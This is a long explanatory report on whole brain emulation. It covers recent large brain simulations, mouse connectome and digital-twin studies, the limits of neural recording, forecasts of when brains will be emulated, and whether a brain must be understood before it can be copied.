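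The model's neurons were leaky points, much like Shiu's, with four kinds of synaptic receptor. The cortical ones had about 1,000 inputs each, although real neurons can have up to 10,000. In total the model had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the 164 trillion estimated for the neocortex alone. It had no delays between neurons and no learning. Even so, each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30. Schons blames the speed of the links between GPUs. Memory was also limited. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same platform, gives a figure of 16 gigabytes per GPU. At that figure, the cluster had about 224 terabytes, a twelfth of what the synapses in Zanichelli's more detailed reference case would need.

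To set the synaptic strengths, Lu and colleagues used functional MRI, which detects the slow changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They repeatedly adjusted the strengths in each block so that the simulated signal tracked the one from Feng's scans. With Feng at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This correlation measures how closely the model was fitted to the scans, not how well it predicts new data.

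The researchers also made the adjustments on a model with only 200 million neurons, then used the results to set up the full model of 86 billion. The two models produced highly consistent signals, which means that functional MRI can barely distinguish them. A good match with functional MRI data is therefore no evidence that the extra neurons do what real ones do.

A second experiment was closer to a prediction. One author lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team adjusted the input to the model's main visual area until its signal matched the real one, kept the resting settings everywhere else, and let the activity spread. The correlation between simulated and real activity was above 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had fitted it, but averaged 0.53 over the brain and was only 0.35 in the brainstem. A separate statistical model used the simulated activity to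 predict ratings that correlated with the real ones at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. All the simulation's information about the pictures came from the participant's recorded brain activity, so it never processed the pictures themselves.

*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that runs on the LineShine supercomputer at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as Lu's.

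### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov, of the Allen Institute in Seattle, presented a simulation that used far fewer neurons in far more detail. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes it as covering the whole mouse cortex, with more than 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that a second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate.

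The cells were based on the Allen Institute's database of recorded neurons, and the wiring on its atlas of connections. Researchers made that atlas by injecting tracers into many mice and tracking the labelled axons, so it shows how strongly one region projects to another but not which neurons connect. The result does not reproduce any particular mouse's cortex, although the university calls it a "virtual copy". The simulation also has no thalamus, brainstem or body. The video in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, not during perception or decision-making.

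Arkhipov described the run as a technical milestone that makes larger models look achievable, and Yamazaki called it "only the first step". The run is good evidence that a supercomputer can simulate millions of detailed neurons, but not that the simulated neurons are connected as they are in a mouse.

| Simulation | Neurons | Detail of each neuron | Source of the wiring | Seconds per simulated second |
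|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | Many compartments | Overlap of model axons and dendrites | Not compared here |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | Single point | Probabilities from anatomy | 578 |
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | Single point | MRI of one person, plus general rules | 65 to 119 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | Over 9 million | Hundreds of compartments | Atlas of links between regions | Up to 32 |

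Neuron count is a poor measure of fidelity, because a modeller can add neurons by copying the same rules. A smaller model from the Allen Institute is a better guide to what fidelity requires. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from mice, then compared the model's responses to moving stripes with those of the mice. By altering the circuit, they made several predictions about its wiring, and independent experiments confirmed some of them.

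Three years later, another group compared the same model with measurements of how current flows through the layers of the cortex, and the two did not match. The group improved the fit by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from higher visual areas. The original model had produced realistic firing with the wrong currents, the kind of error that degeneracy allows. Researchers found the error because they had detailed recordings from the same area, and nobody has comparable recordings for a whole human brain.

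### A cubic millimetre, recorded and mapped

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published something close to this. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste et al., 2025) describes how three laboratories recorded and then mapped the same piece of one mouse's visual cortex.

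Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas used a mouse with a gene that makes excitatory neurons glow when active. They held its head still under a microscope while it ran on a treadmill and watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each over a week. Each session covered only part of the tissue, so they never recorded all of these neurons at once.

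They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices and produced 2 petabytes of data. At Princeton, software aligned the images, traced the cells and detected 524 million synapses. In samples that people checked by hand, 96 per cent of the detected synapses were real, and the software had found 89 per cent of the synapses present.

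The map is much less complete than the number of synapses suggests. Knowing that a synapse exists is of limited use until someone has traced its axon back to the cell. By September 2024 the project had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete. That is under 2 per cent of the 84,035 neurons that the software and proofreaders had separated from one another. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one axon can take from a day to a fortnight.

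To link the recordings to the map, experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand, using cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks. Automatic methods matched about twice as many and agreed with the experts around 90 per cent of the time.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the combined data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They found that excitatory neurons tend to connect to others that respond to similar things, both within a visual area and between areas. Similar responses helped predict which neurons connect even after the researchers accounted for how close their axons and dendrites were. This is direct evidence against relying on closeness alone, as Blue Brain did, because a model could have the right number of synapses in the right places and still connect the wrong neurons.

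### The digital twin

The same mouse also has a digital twin, a model trained on recordings to predict how its neurons will respond. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built the twin as an artificial neural network with four parts:

- The first works out what the mouse could see, given where its eye was pointing.
- The second tracks its running and the size of its pupil, which indicate how alert it was.
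- The third, the core, turns this information into a large set of visual features.
- The fourth combines those features into a prediction for each neuron.

An hour or so of recording is not much data for training a large network, so Wang and colleagues pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They trained one core on the pooled data, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. The approach assumes that mice process images in broadly similar ways and differ mostly in the details.

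They scored the predictions with a normalised correlation:

CC_norm = (correlation between predicted and recorded responses) ÷ (highest correlation that a perfect model could achieve)

The division is necessary because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, and no model can predict that noise. With the shared core, predictions for the typical neuron in a new mouse scored above 0.65 on unseen natural videos after less than 30 minutes of training data. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means the model explains roughly 42 per cent of the predictable variation.

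In a harder test, Wang and colleagues took a network trained entirely on natural videos and tested it on kinds of stimulus absent from the training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The shared core improved predictions for all of them. For the striped patches, a network with the shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while a network without it needed over an hour.

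They also checked whether each model neuron had the same preferences as its real counterpart. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent with the strongest preferences, the twin's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one. For a broader 43 per cent, the typical error was 7 degrees.

The twin is a simulation in the roadmap's sense, not an emulation. Its core consists of standard machine learning components, and no part of it came from the connectome. Its success shows that a network can learn to predict cortical responses without information about the cortex's wiring, but not whether such imitation could ever become emulation. The twin covers only excitatory neurons in part of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching a screen.

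A digital twin is most useful as a laboratory instrument. Researchers can run a twin on more than a million images per neuron, far more than any mouse could watch, and then test the most interesting ones on a living animal. Several groups have confirmed twins' predictions this way. But *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a later study that relied heavily on twins, lists the lack of direct experiments as its first limitation. A twin that is accurate on average can still mispredict how a particular neuron responds to a sufficiently unusual image.

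### Why nobody has recorded a whole brain

Even with a perfect digital twin of the visual cortex, most of the mouse's brain would remain unrecorded. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of September 2025, no method had captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once in any species, including the worm.

The closest attempts fall short in speed or coverage. In young zebrafish, which are transparent and have about 100,000 neurons, researchers have recorded roughly 80 per cent of the brain, but at about one image a second, far too slow to detect single spikes. Another group used molecules that respond directly to voltage and took more than 200 images a second, but recorded only a quarter to a third of the neurons, in a single fish. In the worm, the best recordings cover about half of the nervous system.

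The record for imaging neurons in a mouse is about a million, or 1.4 per cent of the brain, at two images a second. Some mouse neurons fire 50 times a second or more, so this rate is too slow to capture their individual spikes. The main obstacle to imaging the whole brain is that its tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells to the outer 1 to 1.5 mm. Electrodes reach deeper but record only nearby neurons. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, used them to cover 267 brain areas, with 547 probe insertions in 115 mice. Because this survey combines recordings from many brains, it cannot show what one whole brain was doing at any moment.

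Recording is harder when an animal moves, so the largest recordings come from animals with their heads fixed in place. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry can follow about 1,000 neurons. Chemical signals are even harder to record. Chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, but researchers have sensors for only a few of those that carry signals.

Schons thinks that whole-brain recording might arrive soon for small insects, but not until late this century for mice, if at all.

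### Recording from people

The prospects are much worse for humans. Optical recording of single cells generally requires genetic engineering, and light could not reach most of a brain that is more than 90 mm high. Doctors can use electrodes, but only in patients who need surgery or have joined an implant trial. In one study, surgeons inserted dense probes into eight patients during operations and recorded 596 neurons in total, about 100 at a time for 10 to 20 minutes, while the brain moved with every heartbeat and breath. Neuralink's implant, which lets paralysed people control a computer, can stay in place for years, but its 1,024 electrodes cannot sample much of the brain.

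Noninvasive scanners can cover the whole brain, but functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and tracks blood flow, which changes much more slowly than spikes. Lu's model shows that such averages reveal little about individual neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording the whole human brain at the level of single neurons will probably remain permanently out of reach. For the mouse, they mention one speculative exception, "neural dust", which is tiny sensors scattered through the tissue. The forecast about humans is strong, but it rests on more than a lack of money or effort. A living brain must stay intact, cool enough to survive and supplied with blood during measurement, and ethics rules out doing to humans most of what researchers do to mice. A dead brain has none of these constraints, and technicians can take years to image it.

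Researchers can also collect data on individual human neurons from brain tissue that surgeons remove to treat epilepsy or reach a tumour. They can keep slices of this tissue alive long enough to inject current into single neurons and measure how they respond. These measurements show how particular types of human neuron behave, but not what the neurons were doing in the working brain.

### Inferring function from structure

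Because structure is much easier to collect than activity, Zanichelli and colleagues propose to infer activity from structure. Researchers would start with worms, young zebrafish and flies. They would record as many neurons as possible in one animal, switch chosen neurons on and off to see their effects, then preserve the same animal and map its wiring. The map would also label important molecules, such as the receptors at each synapse. With enough matched examples, a model could learn to predict the behaviour of a neuron or synapse from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would then apply that model to labelled maps of mammalian brains, where they cannot measure most of the behaviour directly.

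The Allen Institute expects that a human emulation would need some inference of this kind however much computing power were available. Some evidence suggests that it could work, including the link between synapse size and strength in the mouse and the matching peptides and receptors in the worm. MICrONS also found a loose link between a neuron's function and its shape. Wang and colleagues used the twin's description of a neuron's responses to predict which of 11 shape-based types it belonged to, and were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

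But nobody has yet shown that the full method works, even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. As of late 2025, nobody had produced a whole-brain connectome with molecular labels for any animal. Researchers also do not know which proteins they would need to label. One project Zanichelli and colleagues suggest is to find out by recording from mouse neurons and then mapping the receptors on the same cells.

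Rules learned in one species might also fail in another. For example, macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons in the samples researchers have compared. A model trained on fish or mice would need to be corrected with human data, some of which could come from slices of brain tissue removed during surgery.

The mouse is the natural animal for testing the idea, because researchers can record enough of its neurons, though not all of them, to check the predictions. They could model a piece of cortex from a labelled map, without using any recordings from that animal, and then compare the model's predictions with activity recorded beforehand from thousands of the animal's neurons. MICrONS has the recordings and wiring needed for this test, but its electron microscope images lack the molecular labels.

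## Forecasts of when brains will be understood and emulated

Nobody has run that test yet, and any date for a human emulation depends partly on the result. Forecasters also tend to confuse two dates. One is when neuroscientists will decode the brain, that is, explain what its parts compute and how. The other is when engineers will be able to copy a brain and run the copy. These could be decades apart. Neuroscientists might work out how the cortex learns long before anyone can scan a whole human brain.

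Forecasts of when a brain will be copied are easier to check than forecasts of when one will be decoded. People could test a copy by comparing its behaviour with the original animal's, but there is no agreed standard for what counts as decoding a brain.

### Kurzweil's dates for decoding the brain

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of when the brain will be decoded. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he was confident that researchers would have reverse engineered the human brain by 2029. He gave his reasons in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and the forecasting group AI Impacts reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He expected computers to become fast enough because the cost of computing was falling exponentially. The software would come from studying the brain, and he thought this research was also speeding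 up exponentially. He wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed closely behind the data.

The data have grown much more slowly than that. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective bandwidth of neural recording, which combines the number of neurons with how often each is sampled, rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by 2¹⁷, or about 130,000. Kurzweil used a somewhat different measure, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

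More data would not necessarily have produced understanding on time. Biologists have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years and still cannot explain everything its neurons do. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never expressed the growth of understanding in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so he gave no reason to expect both to be ready by 2029.

In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), Kurzweil again gave 2029 as the date for a functioning artificial brain. By 2013 he also had a theory that the neocortex runs a single algorithm in about 300 million modules, each made of roughly 100 neurons that learn to recognise a pattern. That would take 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual estimate for the whole cerebral cortex.

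In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 researchers would have made significant progress in reverse engineering the brain from scans and would be beginning to understand its algorithms. He also predicted that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. More than 46 per cent of the volunteers who graded his forecasts for *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) could not decide whether the one about specialised regions had come true. It was hard to judge partly because neuroscientists already knew in 1999 that regions differ, so it is unclear what would have had to change for the forecast to come true.

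In June 2024, Kurzweil told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that he still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 (Marcus, 2024, *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*). He defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, which does not require anyone to have decoded the brain. Neuroscientists are nowhere near explaining the whole human brain, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. If large language models reach AGI by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about its date but wrong about how quickly people would come to understand the brain.

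### Sandberg's model of when a brain can be copied

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn guesses about copying into a probability for each year. A Monte Carlo model picks a value at random for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Each run of Sandberg's model goes like this:

1. Pick the level of detail that an emulation needs. The values centre on detailed electrophysiology, the level that the 2007 workshop favoured, with a spread of about one level. This gives the computing power required, *C*.
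2. Pick a hardware budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Pick a future for computing. The program resamples historical data on computing power per dollar and fits an S-shaped curve, *M(t)*, which rises steeply and then levels off. The hardware is ready when *M(t)* × *B* reaches *C*.
4. Pick a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, then pick how long it takes to succeed. The average is about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
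5. Starting from the same year, pick how long neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a standard deviation of 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose that in one run, emulation requires 10²² FLOP/s and the budget is $100 million. The hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If that happens in 2058, scanning succeeds in 2042 and the neuroscience is ready in 2055, the run's result is 2058, the latest of the three dates.

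Sandberg generated 100,000 runs. People quote different medians from the paper because he changed the hardware data between versions:

| Version | Hardware trend | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Runs that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Nordhaus's data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| 1.2, main result | Koh and Magee's data, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
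| 1.2, alternative | Exponential growth without a limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None, given enough time |

The median dates count only the runs in which emulation succeeds, so the overall chance of emulation by those dates is below 50 per cent. In version 1.2, 80 per cent of runs succeed, half of them by 2064, so the overall chance by then is 40 per cent. In the older version, the chance is about 25 per cent by 2059 and never reaches 50 per cent. Both versions assume that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg left out the probability that brains are not computable, or that scans cannot capture what matters, because he saw no way to estimate it.

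Robin Hanson objected to the older version's assumption about computing costs. In most of its runs, the cost of computing nearly reaches a permanent floor by about 2040, and the project's budget never grows. Hanson pointed out that this implies brains grown in wombs could forever remain a cheaper way to compute a mind than anything made in a factory. He could believe that progress in computing would slow, but not that it would soon stop while artificial computing still cost far more than the brain's.

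This is a good reason to distrust the 51 per cent failure rate, but removing the floor does not make the forecast earlier. In Sandberg's exponential version, which has no floor, every run eventually gets fast enough hardware, but the median is half a century later, at 2115. The curve follows the long-run trend in computing, which is slower than the growth after 2000. A steeper exponential would give earlier dates, until scanning or neuroscience became the slowest part. The historical data provide little basis for choosing between the curves. In the main version, the 90 per cent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude.

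Later work casts doubt on some of the model's other assumptions. Sandberg ignored memory because he thought computers would have enough of it many years before they were fast enough. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between chips, not processing speed, are now the main hardware limits for simulations of mammal brains. In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The 2025 report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, instead names experimental data as the main barrier. In Sandberg's model, nearly all of that difficulty falls under neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to estimate.

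Sandberg wanted readers to take the dates "with a great deal of salt", because most of the inputs were his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how the guesses interact. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people will see emulations of small animals long before human ones, so they will have plenty of warning. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already fast enough to run many copies of an emulation.

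### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) emailed a survey to two groups of neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The first group had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories. The second had contributed to COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, between 2022 and 2024. They received 33 responses from the first group and 279 from the second, and 230 of these 312 people answered every required question.

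The survey counted a digital copy as a whole brain emulation only if its behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of the original brain. It asked by which year such an emulation would have existed for at least one worm, one mouse and one human. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
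|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list, which went up in tens to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

Only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the COSYNE group responded, so people with unusual views might be over-represented. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 or $20 for taking part, so it should not have especially attracted emulation enthusiasts. A bigger limitation is that nine-tenths of the sample came from one conference, whose participants are unusually interested in computational approaches to the brain.

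Other answers suggest that the human dates may be too early. The survey asked whether an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memories could in theory be made from its preserved brain. The median probability was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal. On current trends, Schons expects such recordings from humans to be centuries away, if they are possible at all. It is therefore odd that the typical respondent gave human emulation an even chance by 2125. However, these are medians for separate questions, so every respondent may have been consistent, and some may have expected a recording method that doesn't exist yet.

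The survey's wording might also have affected the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that asking AI researchers about the same achievement in different ways can shift their answers by 10 to 15 years. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The brain survey asked about emulation in only one way, and some respondents said the term was ambiguous.

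The survey is good evidence that many neuroscientists take emulation seriously. Only about one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. The survey is much weaker evidence about the date, since nobody has a record of forecasting emulations correctly. The first check will be the worm, which the typical respondent was 90 per cent sure would be emulated by 2055.

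In a later survey of doctors, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 28 per cent of respondents found it plausible that preservation might allow some form of revival, and 47 per cent found it implausible. These figures should not be combined with the neuroscientists' dates, because preservation could succeed long before anyone can emulate a brain, and revival might not involve emulation.

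### Schons's dates by size of brain

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives much earlier dates. He reached them by extrapolating trends in cost and technology and by talking to dozens of experts. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, could exist in three to eight years. The table sets his dates beside the neuroscientists' medians:

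| Brain | Schons, optimistic | Schons, conservative | Neuroscientists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons | About 2029 to 2034 | Not given | 2045 (worm) |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | 2065 |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | 2125 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different targets. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. The survey question was about a copy that behaves just like a particular brain, which is harder. The forecasts also differ because Schons's optimistic dates depend on generous funding and no major setbacks, and his mouse and human dates also depend on the smaller emulations succeeding first.

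The forecast for small brains is the best supported, because researchers have already mapped a fly's brain and recorded most of a young zebrafish's, though too slowly to detect single spikes. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* considers it plausible that researchers will soon record single spikes across whole brains of this size. Schons puts the cost of an insect emulation at about $100 million:

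| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Connectome with molecular labels | $1 million |
| 50 whole-brain recordings | $25 million |
| Connectomes of the same 50 animals | $50 million |
| Virtual body and experiments on neuromodulators | $10 million |
| Growth and pruning of connections | No estimate |
| Interacting neuromodulators | No estimate |
| 20 per cent reserve | $15 million |

Schons expects the recordings and molecular labels to provide part of what the two unpriced items need, but says the further experiments are too uncertain to price. Those two items are also among the main things missing from today's fly models, most of which cannot learn. The budget is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of collecting excellent data on a fly, but not necessarily of emulating one.

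The mouse date depends on a method that nobody has shown to work. Recording every neuron in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The largest recordings so far, of about a million neurons twice a second, produce 2 million, a 7,000-fold gap. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, the gap would close in 55 years, around 2080. At the faster rate Zanichelli and colleagues found for the years since 2008, it would close in the late 2050s.

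Schons's emulated mouse would arrive two decades or more before either date, so its builders would have to infer most of the neurons' behaviour from structure and molecular labels. Schons estimates that finding out whether this is feasible would take two to ten years and $50–100 million, and in late 2025 he knew of no project doing so. A ten-year study starting in 2027 would finish after his optimistic date for the mouse.

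He assumes that costs must fall about a thousandfold to go from mouse to human. If they halved every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, that would take 20 years. If they fell as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, it might take less than ten. He favours the slower end, because many of the genetic and surgical methods that work in mice would be unethical in humans.

Past mapping costs fell more slowly than that. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent ones for small animals cost about $100 per neuron, a roughly fourfold fall per decade. Mapping a mouse neuron still costs more than $1,000, and the price would have to fall to about ten cents for a human connectome to cost less than $10 billion. At the old rate, that would take almost 70 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because fly neurons are harder to trace than worm neurons, and costs may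 now fall much faster given PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading speed. But they would have to keep falling at that faster rate for two decades to meet a date in the late 2040s.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because preparing and scanning tissue is physical work whose speed depends on chemistry. This argument is convincing for any single experiment but less so for the whole timetable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that the chemical steps for a human brain could take as little as several weeks, and that the rest of the scan would speed up in proportion to the number of microscopes and robots. Schons's forecast allows most of its decades for inventing methods, testing them on smaller brains and raising money, and AI could plausibly speed up at least the first of these.

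Funding may be the weakest assumption behind Schons's optimistic dates. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades. At that rate, even $10 billion, the bottom of Schons's range for a human emulation, would equal 20 years of that spending. His dates are therefore best read as a schedule for a project that nobody has funded, rather than a prediction. Funding would not guarantee the dates either, as Markram's failed ten-year promise shows.

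In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave the same three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, and called human emulation "likely a few decades away". The piece describes the 2025 report, which the institute's Anton Arkhipov helped write, so it isn't independent support.

### Individual guesses and crowd forecasts

Specialists disagree about emulation far more than Schons's ranges suggest. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records the views of about 30 researchers who met near Oxford that May. Robert McIntyre, of the company Nectome, argued that a human upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse in a human brain could take one year and cost less than $100 million. That cost is about a thousandth of Schons's estimate for the first human connectome. Hanson thought the age of emulations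 could begin some time in the next century. Niccolò Zanichelli, later a co-author of the 2025 report, doubted that either wiring maps or recordings from brain implants would allow a detailed reconstruction of a human brain.

More than half of McIntyre's five years have passed, and nobody has mapped even a mouse's brain. The workshop's purpose also favoured early dates. Participants discussed whether faster work on emulation could make advanced AI safer, and those who expected AGI soon had a reason to look for the fastest conceivable route. A speaker who describes such a route is claiming only that it might be possible.

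Forecasting websites combine guesses from people with less at stake. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. This is half a century earlier than the neuroscientists' median, and within Schons's conservative range. Metaculus users also seem to expect AGI to arrive well before emulation. In December 2024, 49 of them put the chance at 1.5 per cent on *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*

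A play-money market, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, stood at 80 per cent in August 2025. It resolves as "yes" only if more than 75 per cent of philosophers of mind agree that the emulation preserved someone's psychological continuity and identity. A machine could do everything that matters for AI and still fail this test, so the price is weak evidence of when engineers will have a working copy of a brain.

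Crowds forecast well when people make many predictions, soon learn which were right, and adjust in response. Forecasts of whole brain emulation meet none of these conditions. Metaculus users can revise their estimates as news arrives, but the site does not plan to settle its emulation question until 1 January 2300.

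## Whether a brain must be understood before it can be copied

Forecasters give separate dates for understanding the brain and for copying it, and the order of the two matters as much as either date. If engineers have to understand the brain before they can copy it, someone could use that understanding to build brain-like AI before an emulation exists. If they can copy it without understanding it, an emulation might arrive before anyone knows how brains think.

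Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". A biologist might know how a single Kenyon cell in a fly's mushroom body responds to input, that the mushroom body learns about smells, or how it learns. Everyone in the dispute agrees that an emulation requires knowledge of the cells, but they disagree about whether its builders must also know what the circuits do and how. Knowing the brain's methods would help an AI designer the most.

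### A database and a set of update rules

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the rules for how the brain's state changes from moment to moment. Its builders would have to know how a piece of cortex is arranged and how it responds to signals, but not why it is arranged that way. For example, if neurons must fire in rhythm for the brain to combine separate features into one concept, a correct model of the neurons and their connections would produce that rhythm even if its builders did not know about it.

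People run software every day without understanding how it works. Someone who has a compiled program for factoring large numbers can copy the file, run it and get correct answers without translating the machine instructions back into readable code to work out the method. Robin Hanson similarly told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a programmer can write an emulator for an old computer without knowing how the programs on it work.

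To write an emulator, a programmer needs to know how the original machine works. Timothy Lee, quoted in Hanson's *Signal Mappers Decouple*, objected that engineers design a computer to a specification, which defines which details an emulator must reproduce and which it can ignore. Brains have no specification, so a modeller has to judge which details matter. The comparison between emulating a brain and emulating a computer therefore holds only if biologists come to know the brain's parts about as well as engineers know a processor. The roadmap lists this as an assumption, called component tractability.

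How much modellers must understand also depends on how detailed the model is. A model of every molecule would rely mostly on basic physics, but would need an impossible amount of computing power. A model of the brain as a few hundred connected modules would run on modest hardware, but its builders would have to know what each module computes. Between these extremes, modellers can use computing power to make up for what they don't understand.

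Sandberg and Bostrom thought that builders would need some functional understanding of the brain. Researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they need to know something about the brain's higher-level behaviour to test a model of it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this knowledge to remain far short of a full explanation of the mind. They also expected emulation to help neuroscientists, who could test their theories on a working copy.

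### Koene's argument from validation

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, came to think that builders would need to understand much more about the brain than he had once supposed. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he still accepted that they would not need to understand the whole brain. But he criticised the roadmap for concentrating on scanning and neglecting system identification, the task of working out the rule that turns a component's inputs into its outputs.

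Koene's example of system identification was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, a replacement for part of a brain region that forms memories. Berger treated a piece of tissue as a black box and fitted a mathematical function that linked the spikes going in to the spikes coming out. A device that computes the function can then replace the tissue. This is evidence that engineers can replace a small piece of brain without knowing why it works, provided they can record its inputs and outputs.

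In a later podcast interview, Koene called his earlier emphasis on copying the mechanisms "a bit naïve". It assumed that researchers would collect the right data, convert them correctly into parameters and choose the right model, but they would have to test each step. A tester has to know how a human hippocampus works to check whether a model works like one. It makes sense to ask whether the model matches a particular person's hippocampus only after that check. Koene still thinks builders could copy an individual without understanding everything about them, because the scan would supply the personal details.

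Researchers could test a model without a theory of what the brain region is for, by hiding half of their recordings from the modellers and checking whether the model predicts them. This would catch many errors but not all. For example, the Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex produced realistic firing with the wrong electrical currents. Rhythms are also a poor test because almost any network with feedback will oscillate, as a participant in the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* pointed out. A failed test also doesn't reveal what the modellers left out.

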